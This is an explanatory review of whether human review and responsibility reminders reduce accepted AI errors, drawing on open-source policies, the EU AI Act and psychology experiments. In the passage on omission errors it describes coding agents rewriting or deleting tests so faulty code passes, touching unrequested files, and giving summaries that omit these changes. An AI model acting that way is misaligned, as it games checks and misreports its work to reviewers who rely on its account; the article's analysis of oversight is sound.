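# Human review and responsibility reminders in AI-assisted work: do they prevent errors?

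## What counts as review and as a reminder of responsibility

In human-in-the-loop review, an artificial intelligence (AI) system's output takes effect only after a person has inspected or approved it. A responsibility reminder is any message or rule stating that users are responsible for the AI output they accept. Employers, software companies and regulators tend to use the two together in programming, legal drafting, medical diagnosis and other work where AI output could be wrong. Programmers constantly hear that AI tools make mistakes and that any code they keep is their responsibility.

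These practices assume that people who know they are responsible will check more, and that people who check more will find the errors. Either assumption can fail on its own, so the outcome to watch is accepted errors, meaning flaws in AI output that the person let through. These are fairly easy to see in programming, because open-source projects publish their rules on AI and software teams record who approved which change.

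### Four points where a person can stop an error

Suppose a developer at an online shop wants password-reset links to stop working after 30 minutes. She starts typing a function, and her editor proposes the rest. GitHub, which sells the AI coding tool Copilot, calls this an inline suggestion. She reads the few lines and presses a key to accept them. If the code measures a link's age in seconds but compares it with a limit of 1,800,000 milliseconds, links would stay valid for 1.8 million seconds, or nearly three weeks, and her first chance to notice the error would be when she accepts the suggestion.

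She hands the rest of the job to a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands itself. Before the agent installs a package (a bundle of code that other people wrote), a permission prompt asks her to approve that one action. She sees a one-line command, but none of the code that the package will bring in. According to the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from the software security nonprofit OWASP, many developers skip these prompts by enabling auto-accept, which lets the agent act with the developer's full permissions and very little oversight.

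When the agent finishes, the developer can check her own change. She has a diff, which lists every line added or removed, and she knows better than anyone what she meant to build. Contributors to LLVM, a widely used set of components for making compilers, must read and review all AI-generated code before they ask anyone else to look at it.

The last stage is the pull request, a proposed set of code changes that others can review before it is merged into a project. A colleague reads the diff, comments and approves, somebody merges the changes, and an automated pipeline builds the software and puts it on the shop's servers. The colleague brings a fresh view but did not follow the work, and relies on the developer's description of it. GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* places accountability for the result with "the developer who hits 'Merge.'"

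The automated tests in this example pass because the only relevant test requests a link and follows it immediately. The unit mix-up is a silent defect, meaning that it passes the available tests and gives no visible sign of failure, and customers won't complain that a link lasted too long. Human review can add the most by catching silent defects, since tests already catch many of the visible ones.

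The same developer is responsible for three of the four chances to catch an error, and a flaw that is hard to see in a suggestion is usually still hard to see in a diff. The four checks are therefore not independent. If they were, and each stopped half of the errors that reached it, only about 6 in 100 errors would reach the running software. New AI code can also skip the earlier checks. Copilot's code review feature posts suggested changes on a pull request, and users can apply them "with a couple of clicks", according to GitHub's documentation.

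### Reminders, from weak to strong

A reminder's strength here means how much it requires of the user and what happens if the user ignores it. A stronger reminder does not necessarily prevent more errors.

Terms of service are the weakest kind of reminder. In its current terms, effective since 27 April 2026, GitHub warns that AI output may be inaccurate, incomplete or non-functional, and tells users, "You are responsible for reviewing, testing, and validating any Output before use." Users also agree to cover GitHub's losses from claims over AI output that they build into their own products. They accept these terms when they open an account, perhaps years before accepting a particular line of code, and the editor has no corresponding step. The terms can legally determine who pays even if nobody checks the output.

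Some reminders are standing notices in the interface, such as the small line near ChatGPT's message box warning that the chatbot can make mistakes. This kind of notice is present when the person decides, but it is identical for right and wrong answers, so it doesn't help the reader choose which ones to check.

A caveat written by the model can point the reviewer to a particular weakness. *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the documentation for the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), requires an assistant to say explicitly if it could not reproduce a bug, or could not build or test a fix, because maintainers lose too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes. But such caveats only cover weaknesses that the model detects, and a reader may take a missing caveat to mean that there are no problems.

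The next type is the signed statement. Every Linux kernel contributor ends a submission with a "Signed-off-by" line containing their name. The kernel documentation forbids AI agents to add this line and makes the human submitter responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code. Formally, the signature refers only to the Developer Certificate of Origin, which concerns the contributor's right to submit the code under the project's licence. The documentation includes the duty to review in the same list, so the signature implies a review but doesn't describe one.

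The strongest reminder names a person who is accountable for the change, meaning that they expect to have to explain or answer for it to someone else. Under LLVM's rule, contributors are always considered the authors, are "fully accountable for their contributions", and should be able to answer reviewers' questions about the work. *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, similarly says that contributors must be "able to defend everything you submit". If they can't, maintainers may reject the work without reviewing it in detail. OWASP recommends that companies assign a human owner to every AI-generated change and record who approved it. Courts have gone further and sanctioned lawyers over citations that a chatbot invented.

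These project rules have more than one purpose. *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, the note that introduced LLVM's rule, cites a rise during 2025 in "nuisance contributions" made with language models. The concern is maintainers' time. LLVM calls a change that takes more work to review than it is worth an "extractive contribution", and moderators can lock the discussion if the contributor does not improve it. Such a rule could keep every nuisance contribution out of the queue without reducing the number of subtle bugs in merged code.

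Written rules also depend on people following them. The Linux kernel documentation for version 7.0 called for an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool used in a contribution. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the kernel developer Sasha Levin proposed dropping this requirement. About 10% of the 18,533 commits (recorded changes) then in version 7.3 carried the line, but developers believed that AI use was much more common. Some contributors had not heard of the rule, and others left the line out on purpose. Under the proposal, contributors would remain fully responsible for their submissions.

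Nobody knows the true share of AI-assisted commits, so the 10% cannot be converted into a compliance rate. But disclosure requires only one line of text, and anyone can see when that line is missing. Nothing comparable shows when a contributor has skipped reading the AI's code.

### Automation bias and reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking for oneself. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into commission errors, where people act on wrong output, and omission errors, where people miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

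Invented packages are an example of commission in code. AI assistants frequently recommend packages that do not exist, and OWASP warns that attackers watch for these names and publish malicious packages under them. If a developer then runs the suggested install command, she puts the attacker's code on her own machine. Checking the creation date and download count on the package's page would often have raised suspicion.

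The reset links can also illustrate omission. If the shop did have a test confirming that each link expires exactly 30 minutes after its creation, the faulty code would fail it. To make the tests pass, the agent might rewrite that test to check only that a link has some expiry time. Everything on the screen would then be true, but the agent's summary would describe only the new feature, and the colleague would approve it. According to OWASP, agents do weaken and delete tests, and they routinely touch files outside the requested change, which reviewers miss because they are focused on what the developer asked for. OWASP ranks this as the most common failure of review with coding agents, though it offers no counts.

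A reminder to "check the output" is usable advice against a commission error, because what needs checking is in front of the reader. To catch an omission error, the reader has to look somewhere that nothing on the screen points to.

Distrust can go too far as well. Researchers therefore sort each decision by whether the output was right and whether the person accepted it:

| | AI output is right | AI output is wrong |
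|---|---|---|
| **Person accepts it** | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance (an accepted error) |
| **Person rejects it** | Underreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Underreliance is easy to overlook in code because it doesn't cause an incident. A developer who discards a correct AI-written function and writes her own loses an hour, and may add a bug that the original didn't have.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

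Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, addresses automation bias in its rules for human oversight of "high-risk" systems. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A general coding assistant is not in that group, so for programmers the Article is mostly useful as an example of what lawmakers expect review to achieve.

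The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers (the companies that develop a system) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to keep in mind that people may trust the output too much or without thinking, which the Article calls automation bias. This definition fits commission errors better than omission errors, since a missing warning counts as "output" only on a generous reading. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must each verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

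Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe this as apparently the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat it as a duty to notify and only tell overseers that the bias exists. They argue for a stricter reading, in which measures must reduce the bias itself, and cite the same Article's requirement that oversight be effective.

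The stricter reading is hard to apply because providers control only some of the causes of automation bias. They control the interface and the instructions, but the organisations that deploy a system decide on workload and training, which also affect the bias. Article 26 requires those organisations to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not mention automation bias. Proof is an even harder problem, because a single bad decision rarely shows that bias caused it, and some decisions have no agreed right answer to compare them with. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who might look at time stamps for signs that overseers were not paying attention. They also warn that a provider anxious to comply could design a system that pushes overseers to reject too much, which would harm the deployer and the people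 affected by the decisions.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI inside regulated products, but lawmakers postponed both dates in July 2026. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as the reasons. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

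### What to measure

Terms of service, signatures and statutes settle who is responsible for an error after it happens. Finding out whether they prevent errors requires comparing how many errors people accept with and without a reminder or review. Suppose that programmers who see no notice accept 40 of 100 flawed suggestions, and similar programmers who see one accept 35. The notice has then prevented five accepted errors. The comparison must also include the minutes spent checking, the reviewers' attention and the sound suggestions that people rejected, because a reminder so alarming that people rejected everything would bring accepted errors down to zero but make the tool pointless.

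## Why people check less, and what a reminder could change

Checking a suggestion always takes time but only helps if the suggestion is wrong. Suppose that 2 in 100 suggestions are flawed, and that a careful check takes five minutes and finds half of the flaws. A developer who checks all 100 spends 500 minutes, more than a normal working day, to catch one error. If that error would have taken her an afternoon to fix later, she would have saved time by accepting every suggestion.

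On this account, skipping the check can be reasonable, depending on how often the AI is wrong, how long a check takes, how often checks succeed, and how much an accepted error would harm the reviewer. A reminder might persuade reviewers that the AI is wrong more often than they thought, or that an accepted error would harm them more. It doesn't make checking quicker or more likely to succeed.

### Cheaper checks and higher stakes

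Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, and so should check more when checking gets easier or matters more. They tested this account in five experiments with 731 people. Other researchers had blamed overreliance on mental biases that people can hardly avoid.

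Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed in pilot tests. The mazes were 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares, and the main outcome was how often people accepted a wrong exit.

When the AI gave only its answer, people accepted more wrong exits on the medium mazes than on the small ones. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. If the answer was wrong, the route went through a wall, so they could check it by following the line. Highlighting the route reduced overreliance on the AI in the large mazes but made no clear difference in the small and medium ones. The researchers had predicted a benefit in the medium mazes too, and suggested afterwards that these weren't hard enough. That may be right, but it is difficult to refute unless someone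 can say in advance how hard a task has to be for the highlighting to help.

The format of the explanation also mattered. People accepted more wrong exits when the AI gave its route as a list of directions ("left, up, right") than when it showed the highlighted line, and about as many as with no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the route turned blue after passing through a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit. People apparently rejected the AI's answer once they knew it was wrong, but had difficulty finding out. For a programmer, a failing test is a bit like the blue line, while an agent's written summary is more like the list of directions.

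To vary the stakes, the researchers paid 114 people 1 cent for each correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. People accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned 50 cents. In the last experiment, 76 people could give up part of their reward to get an explanation. They gave up more for a highlighted route on medium mazes than on small ones, and more for a highlighted route than for written directions.

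These results support the effort account, but the setting favoured it. The participants were online workers solving puzzles that some of them enjoyed, and the AI's explanations of wrong answers always contained visible evidence of the mistake. The higher bonus was also large for a study that paid $4 for 20 minutes. A responsibility reminder offers a much weaker incentive, which is the possibility of blame if someone later traces an error to the person who accepted it. If the effort account is right, a reminder will help most when the threat of blame is believable and checking takes little effort.

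### When rejecting the AI takes extra work

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when only rejecting the AI's answer takes extra work. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong. Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the others also had to type in the right one.

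People who had to type a correction accepted more wrong figures, but they also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, against 66% for the other group). This small advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between participants.

Half of the participants could also win a £0.75 bonus if they finished among the most accurate 10%, but the offer had no meaningful effect. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small or seemed too hard to win, or that people were already doing their best. With the maze bonus, by contrast, every correct answer earned money.

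Rejecting code usually takes work as well. A developer has to write a replacement or ask the AI for one, and a colleague who objects to a pull request has to explain why. If a company reminds reviewers of their responsibility but also makes them document every rejection, the extra paperwork could cancel out the reminder's effect.

### Threshold and discrimination

The typing requirement seems to have made people more reluctant to reject anything, whether right or wrong. Signal detection theory separates this reluctance from the ability to tell right from wrong. It assumes that each suggestion arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Flawed suggestions arouse more on average, but some look perfectly fine and some sound ones look odd. The reviewer rejects everything above a certain level of suspicion, which is the threshold. Discrimination is how far apart the flawed and sound suggestions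 are on the scale of suspicion, and its usual measure is d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(share of flawed suggestions rejected) − z(share of sound suggestions rejected)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is about −1.64. A reviewer who rejects flawed and sound suggestions equally often has a d′ of 0, no matter how many she rejects.

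Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 suggestions, of which 100 are flawed. She rejects 40% of the flawed ones and 5% of the sound ones, so she accepts 60 errors and loses 45 sound suggestions. Her d′ is −0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.4. Now imagine two reminders that each lead her to reject 64% of the flawed suggestions:

| | Flawed suggestions rejected | Sound suggestions rejected | Errors accepted | Sound suggestions lost | d′ |
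|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No reminder** | 40% | 5% | 60 | 45 | 1.4 |
| **Reminder that only lowers the threshold** | 64% | 15% | 36 | 135 | 1.4 |
| **Reminder that improves discrimination** | 64% | 5% | 36 | 45 | 2.0 |

Both reminders prevent 24 accepted errors, but the one that only lowers the threshold also leads people to reject 90 sound suggestions, nearly four for each error prevented. That could still be worthwhile if the errors are security holes and rejecting a sound suggestion means ten minutes of retyping. But the two reminders would look equally good in an experiment that counted only accepted errors.

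A general warning doesn't identify which suggestions are wrong, so its most direct effect should be on the reviewer's threshold. It could improve discrimination indirectly if it prompted the reviewer to run the code or look up an unfamiliar package. The psychology experiment *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* offers a rough parallel, since being filmed probably makes people feel answerable for their performance. Filming shifted people's thresholds but had no significant effect on discrimination (d′), although the result was close to significance (p = 0.068), so a small effect remains possible.

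### Rare errors are easier to miss

People also miss things more often when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with searches modelled on airport baggage screening. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

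*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity mainly changes how much evidence people need before they report a target. They needed more when targets were rare, and the average shift was very large, at 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Professional searchers, such as radiologists and security officers, did not differ significantly from novices. The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8, because small studies tended to report the most extreme results. The analysis also excluded more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons because they lacked the necessary data.

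If only 10 of the 1,000 suggestions in the worked example are flawed, the reviewer with the same habits as before accepts 6 errors and rejects about 50 sound suggestions. Only 4 of her 54 or so rejections are justified, compared with 40 of 85 when flaws were common, so she has good reason to become less suspicious. If she raises her threshold until she rejects only 1% of the sound suggestions, with the same d′ of 1.4, she catches about 18% of the flawed ones. She then makes far fewer mistakes overall, about 18 instead of 56, but accepts 8 of the 10 errors instead of 6.

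When the AI is more reliable, the reminder that lowers the threshold makes the reviewer reject more sound suggestions for each error it prevents, even if its effect on her is the same. If it again raised the share of wrong suggestions she rejects from 40% to 64%, and the share of sound ones from 5% to 15%, it would prevent between two and three accepted errors and lead her to reject about 99 more sound suggestions, or roughly 41 for each error prevented. Her experience also weakens the reminder's effect, because most of the suggestions she sees after reading it will be fine.

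It is unclear how strongly the prevalence effect applies to code review. Reading code is very different from searching an image. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. Code reviewers seldom learn this, especially about silent defects. In some classification tasks without feedback, people put more items into a category when it became rarer, which is the opposite effect.

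Attempts to remove the effect have mostly failed. Wolfe's group tried seven changes, including slowing people down and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of them helped people find more of the rare targets. That change used short bursts of searching with common targets and feedback, and it also increased false alarms. Since searching in pairs didn't help, adding a second reviewer may not solve the problem either, although a developer and a colleague have more to contribute separately than two people looking at one image.

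Some newer results are more encouraging. The psychology paper *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports a benefit from mixing in known targets and giving people feedback on them. A software team could try something similar by planting known bugs in the code under review. But the probes seemed to help mainly with the kind of target they contained, so reviewers trained on planted unit mix-ups might not get better at spotting a missing permission check. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that people's own motivation can also help, so a reminder might help if it makes reviewers care about the result.

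Even when errors are fairly common overall, each kind can be very rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of forbidden item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a code reviewer who regularly finds clumsy variable names could still be poor at finding an authentication bug that appears once a year.

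A change of threshold may not be the whole explanation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If they are right, a well-timed reminder might improve detection by bringing reviewers' attention back to the task, whereas a notice they read last month would do little.

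### Watching a system that usually works

Engineers met a similar problem in automated factories and aircraft before AI coding tools existed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that operators do not monitor an automatic system effectively after it has worked acceptably for a long time. She cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could stay attentive for only about half an hour when very little was happening. Reading a diff involves more activity than watching a steady dial, so the half-hour limit may not apply to code. But if strong motivation could not keep people attentive, a reminder that works by motivating them is unlikely to do so for long.

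Researchers call this lack of monitoring complacency, though it is less of a character flaw than the word suggests. In their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey conclude that it arises when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Coding agents encourage this situation because developers hand jobs over to them in order to work on something else. A reminder could draw a developer back to the agent's work, but it would take her attention away from her own task. If her workload stays the same, she will probably soon return to that task.

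Automation can also hide its own failures. Bainbridge noted that an automatic controller may compensate for a developing fault, so operators see no trend until the process is beyond control. Similarly, if an AI agent rewrites a test so that faulty code passes, a reviewer who checks the test results more carefully still won't find the fault. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, which their designers would have to arrange.

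One traditional way to keep operators attentive was to make them write down instrument readings. Bainbridge observed that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." A reviewer could presumably also tick a box or sign off a change without taking in the code.

People also pay less attention to a reminder the more often they see it, an effect called habituation. A notice that looks the same beside every answer gives them little reason to reread it. A reminder should therefore work best when it is new and become less effective over time, and one that appears only beside doubtful output should stay effective longer than one that is always there. An experiment that shows people a notice once may overestimate its effect after months of daily use.

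### What a reminder leaves out

Even if a reminder gets a reviewer to read the next change with full attention, she may still lack the knowledge to find the error. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people caught 82% of the figures with a simple slip, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for what counted as a valid figure, even though those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen.

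Lack of knowledge also led people to reject correct information. One table contained a figure that participants could recognise as correct only if they knew the difference between two ways of calculating emissions from purchased electricity. Just 21% accepted it. Telling the rest that they were responsible for the answer would not have taught them the difference, and might have made them more confident in rejecting the figure.

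Extra time has a less certain effect. After adjusting for other differences, Beck and colleagues found that people who spent longer on the task accepted fewer wrong figures but also rejected more correct ones. Without the adjustment, time and accuracy were practically unrelated. Nobody assigned people to work faster or slower, so the slower ones may have been more careful or more confused. Still, a thorough check takes time, and a reminder doesn't give any more of it to a developer who has 20 changes to approve before lunch.

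Reviewers also need to know how the work reached its current state. Bainbridge described operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who had to take over suddenly had little information to act on. A colleague who reviews an agent's pull request is in a similar position, because she did not see the attempts the agent abandoned or the assumptions it made.

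Skills also fade when people stop using them. Bainbridge called the job of monitoring automation "very boring but very responsible" and pointed out that it gave operators no opportunity to acquire or maintain the abilities the job required. The same could happen to developers who approve much more code than they write. For the password-reset links, a comment that the function measures age in seconds would probably help the reviewer more than another reminder that she is responsible for the result.

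## Experiments with notices that the AI can be wrong

Most notices on AI products are milder than the responsibility reminders in open-source projects, because they are vaguer than a comment about one line of code and don't mention who is responsible for the result. They are easy to test because researchers can show a notice to some people and not others. The main experiments used exam questions, medical cases and articles, so their results apply to programming only by analogy.

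### A disclaimer on law-school questions and jars of beans

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave four questions to each of 400 online workers in the United States. Two were difficult logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and two asked how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers prepared good and bad advice beforehand and assigned it at random, so about half of the LSAT advice was wrong.

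One group of about 100 people saw the plain advice. Another saw the same advice above a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information" and added that the model might not know the full context. A third saw uncertainty highlighting, which shaded words red or pink if the model had given them a low probability. The last group got an implicit answer, in which the advice supported an option without naming it or set out the calculation for the jar without the final step.

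Bo and colleagues analysed only the cases where a participant's first answer differed from the advice, since only then did the person have to choose between them. These are the LSAT results, with p-values for the comparison with plain advice:

| | Followed wrong advice (overreliance) | Rejected right advice (underreliance) | Appropriate reliance ratio | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain advice** | 56% | 34% | 1.17 | 0.3 |
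| **Disclaimer** | 44% (p = 0.05) | 29% (p = 0.2) | 1.62 (p = 0.04) | 0.7 |
| **Uncertainty highlighting** | 38% (p = 0.01) | 48% (p = 0.1) | 1.35 (p = 0.2) | 0.4 |
| **Implicit answer** | 37% (p = 0.002) | 42% (p = 0.2) | 1.54 (p = 0.09) | 0.5 |

The ratio is the share of right advice people followed divided by the share of wrong advice they followed, so 1 means they followed both equally often. Overreliance was lower in all three groups than with plain advice, although the reduction in the disclaimer group fell just short of significance. Unlike the disclaimer group, the other two groups also rejected more of the right advice, and only the disclaimer group had a significantly better ratio.

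The ratio has a weakness, because people can improve it just by becoming more suspicious. If a reminder only lowered the reviewer's threshold, as in the earlier example, the ratio would rise from about 1.6 to 2.4 while d′ stayed the same. Here, d′ (which can be calculated from the first two columns) also rises with the disclaimer. But part of that rise comes from the small drop in underreliance, which could easily be due to chance.

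The numbers are also small. Each group gave about 175 usable answers, roughly half of them after wrong advice, so the 12-point drop in overreliance amounts to about ten answers. Across both tasks, the researchers made 12 reliance comparisons between the disclaimer and the plain advice. Two were significant, including the improved LSAT ratio, which only narrowly reached significance. The groups' final scores on the LSAT questions did not differ significantly. Many participants were wrong before they saw any advice, and switching from one wrong answer to another counted as overreliance but did not lower their scores.

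In the jar task, the disclaimer made people more cautious but not clearly better at telling good advice from bad. Advice counted as good if it was closer to the true count than the person's own estimate. If any movement towards the advice counts as reliance, overreliance was 85% with plain advice and 78% with the disclaimer, a difference that could be due to chance. Underreliance was 9% in both groups. If only almost complete adoption of the advice counts, overreliance fell from 32% to 21% (p = 0.02), but underreliance rose from 53% to 61% (p = 0.2). The ratio did not improve significantly under any definition.

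Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before and after the advice. Across all four groups, confidence on the LSAT questions rose more after a wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than after a right one (p = 0.02). Only the disclaimer group gained significantly less confidence from following wrong advice than from following right advice (p = 0.04), and it showed no such difference on the jars. Bo and colleagues chart the size of these changes but don't give exact figures.

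Their explanation for the difference between the tasks is tentative. The advice about the jars was longer and more detailed, so some people may have used it as a shortcut while others ignored it. On the LSAT questions, the disclaimer may have made people hesitate just enough to interrupt their habit of agreeing.

Another possible reason is that people could check the LSAT advice. The passage and all five options were on the screen, so anyone who took the disclaimer seriously could reread the argument. The advice about the jars started from guesses, such as a jar height of 10 cm, that participants couldn't reliably confirm from the photographs. Participants were also told not to consult outside sources. This explanation would fit the maze experiments, in which people accepted fewer wrong answers when checking was easy. But each task had only two questions, so the difference could also come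 from a peculiarity of one question.

### ChatGPT's own warning

ChatGPT's own warning is shorter: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested it on 186 fourth-year medical students in two groups. Each student read three cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. The student then saw feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, explaining why the other diagnosis was correct, and could change the answer. One group saw the warning displayed prominently, and the other did not. Students changed 15.9% of their diagnoses with the warning and 15.3% without it.

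The paper's title is stronger than its evidence. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. As Kıyak and colleagues note, the students also gave ChatGPT's advice only about half the weight that people gave to advisers in earlier research, which left little reliance for a warning to reduce. The researchers deliberately made every case ambiguous, so a student who switched had not clearly made an error. The trial therefore measured how readily people take advice, which is only indirectly related to how often they accept errors.

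There was one hint that the warning prompted some thought. Among students who kept their original diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of those who didn't (p = 0.059).

Spearing, Gile and colleagues tested the same wording on the general public in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025). In their first experiment, 603 American adults in six groups each read an article. Five groups read a one-sided defence of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to write this article, and one group saw the warning straight after reading it. All participants then rated their agreement with seven statements about the theory from 0 to 10.

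People who read the misleading article agreed with its claims more than people who read an unrelated one, and the warning made no significant difference (p = 0.64). An experiment that is too small can also produce a nonsignificant result, so the researchers ran a second analysis, which found that the data were nearly six times as likely if the warning had no effect as if it had one.

One group first read a longer warning, of 174 words, that AI systems can reproduce human biases and invent facts. They trusted AI-generated information less, but the article still influenced them about as much as it did everyone else. Spearing and colleagues suspect that these people knew too little about economics to find the flaws, even when they were suspicious.

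In a second experiment with 620 people, the researchers added a 77-word correction after the article. It said the article's evidence was largely incorrect and gave the main criticisms of the theory. People who read the correction agreed less with the misleading claims, but there was no statistically clear difference between the correction and the long warning. Only people who got both the long warning and the correction showed no clear difference in agreement from people who had never read the article.

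Agreement with a disputed economic theory is a rough proxy for accepting a bug, but the result fits the earlier point that reviewers need knowledge as well as suspicion.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies and concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it examined. General warnings are also among the easiest measures for an organisation to add. The review's conclusion seems fair, but it doesn't independently confirm the three experiments above, because its evidence on general warnings comes mainly from them. Two of the experiments found no effect, and the third found a benefit on one of its two tasks.

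### Warnings about known weak spots

More specific warnings seem to work better in the review, though the evidence is limited. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested short statements of how accurate an AI is on one type of item. For example, a statement about a spam filter might say that it wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time.

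In the experiment, 225 participants looked for fake reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. On each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 had help from an AI after reading that it was 90% accurate, and 25 had the same help but also saw the AI's accuracy on particular types of item. They saw this extra information on 10 of the 30 items, which belonged to two types that the AI handled much worse than the rest.

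People who saw the statements could be more accurate because they corrected more of the AI's mistakes on the items with a statement and relied on the AI more on the other items, where it was usually right. A general warning is unlikely to have the second effect, because it applies equally to every answer. The statements did not always improve accuracy, because their effect depended on how obvious the AI's mistakes already were and on whether people could find the right answer once they knew the AI's was wrong.

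The statements had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the AI. In the misinformation experiments, the long warning reduced trust but not the article's influence. A survey of users' trust is therefore a poor way to find out whether a notice stops people from accepting errors.

Cabrera and colleagues did not include a group with a general warning, so their experiment can't show directly that specific warnings work better. Their groups of 25 were also small. Weak spots are harder to find in practice than in the experiment, where the researchers could choose types of item on which the AI did badly. A coding assistant handles a very wide range of tasks, and its weaknesses may change with each new model. A company that found one could, for example, put a note beside time calculations warning that the assistant often confuses seconds with milliseconds. Cabrera and colleagues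 advise keeping such messages to failures that are common or serious, partly to limit habituation.

### Caveats in the model's own words

A caveat written by the model can also vary from answer to answer, without anyone first identifying where the model tends to be wrong. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three of the four groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person caveat such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For another, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The third group saw no caveats, and the fourth had no AI. Everyone could search the web.

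People who saw no caveats answered 63.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 67.9% for people who saw impersonal caveats and 72.8% for people who saw first-person ones. The difference between impersonal caveats and no caveats was not statistically significant. People without the AI scored 74.2%, so the first-person caveats offset most of the accuracy lost by using an assistant that was wrong half of the time.

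The researchers placed the caveats at random, so a caveat didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong. In the first-person group, people accepted 56% of wrong answers without a caveat and 48% of those with one. They also rejected 8% of right answers without a caveat and 11% of those with one. These rates give a d′ of about 1.3 with or without a caveat, so the caveat seems to have made people more suspicious without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The impersonal caveats reduced acceptance of wrong answers more, from 67% to 52%, but rejection of right answers also rose, from 5% to 17%.

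One participant treated a missing caveat as reassurance, writing, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time." But overall, people in the first-person group were less likely to accept a wrong answer that had no caveat, doing so 56% of the time, compared with 67% in the group that never saw caveats. Seeing some caveats may have made them warier of the system. The impersonal caveats had no such effect on answers without a caveat. All of these figures for right and wrong answers come from an exploratory analysis, so they are less reliable than the overall scores.

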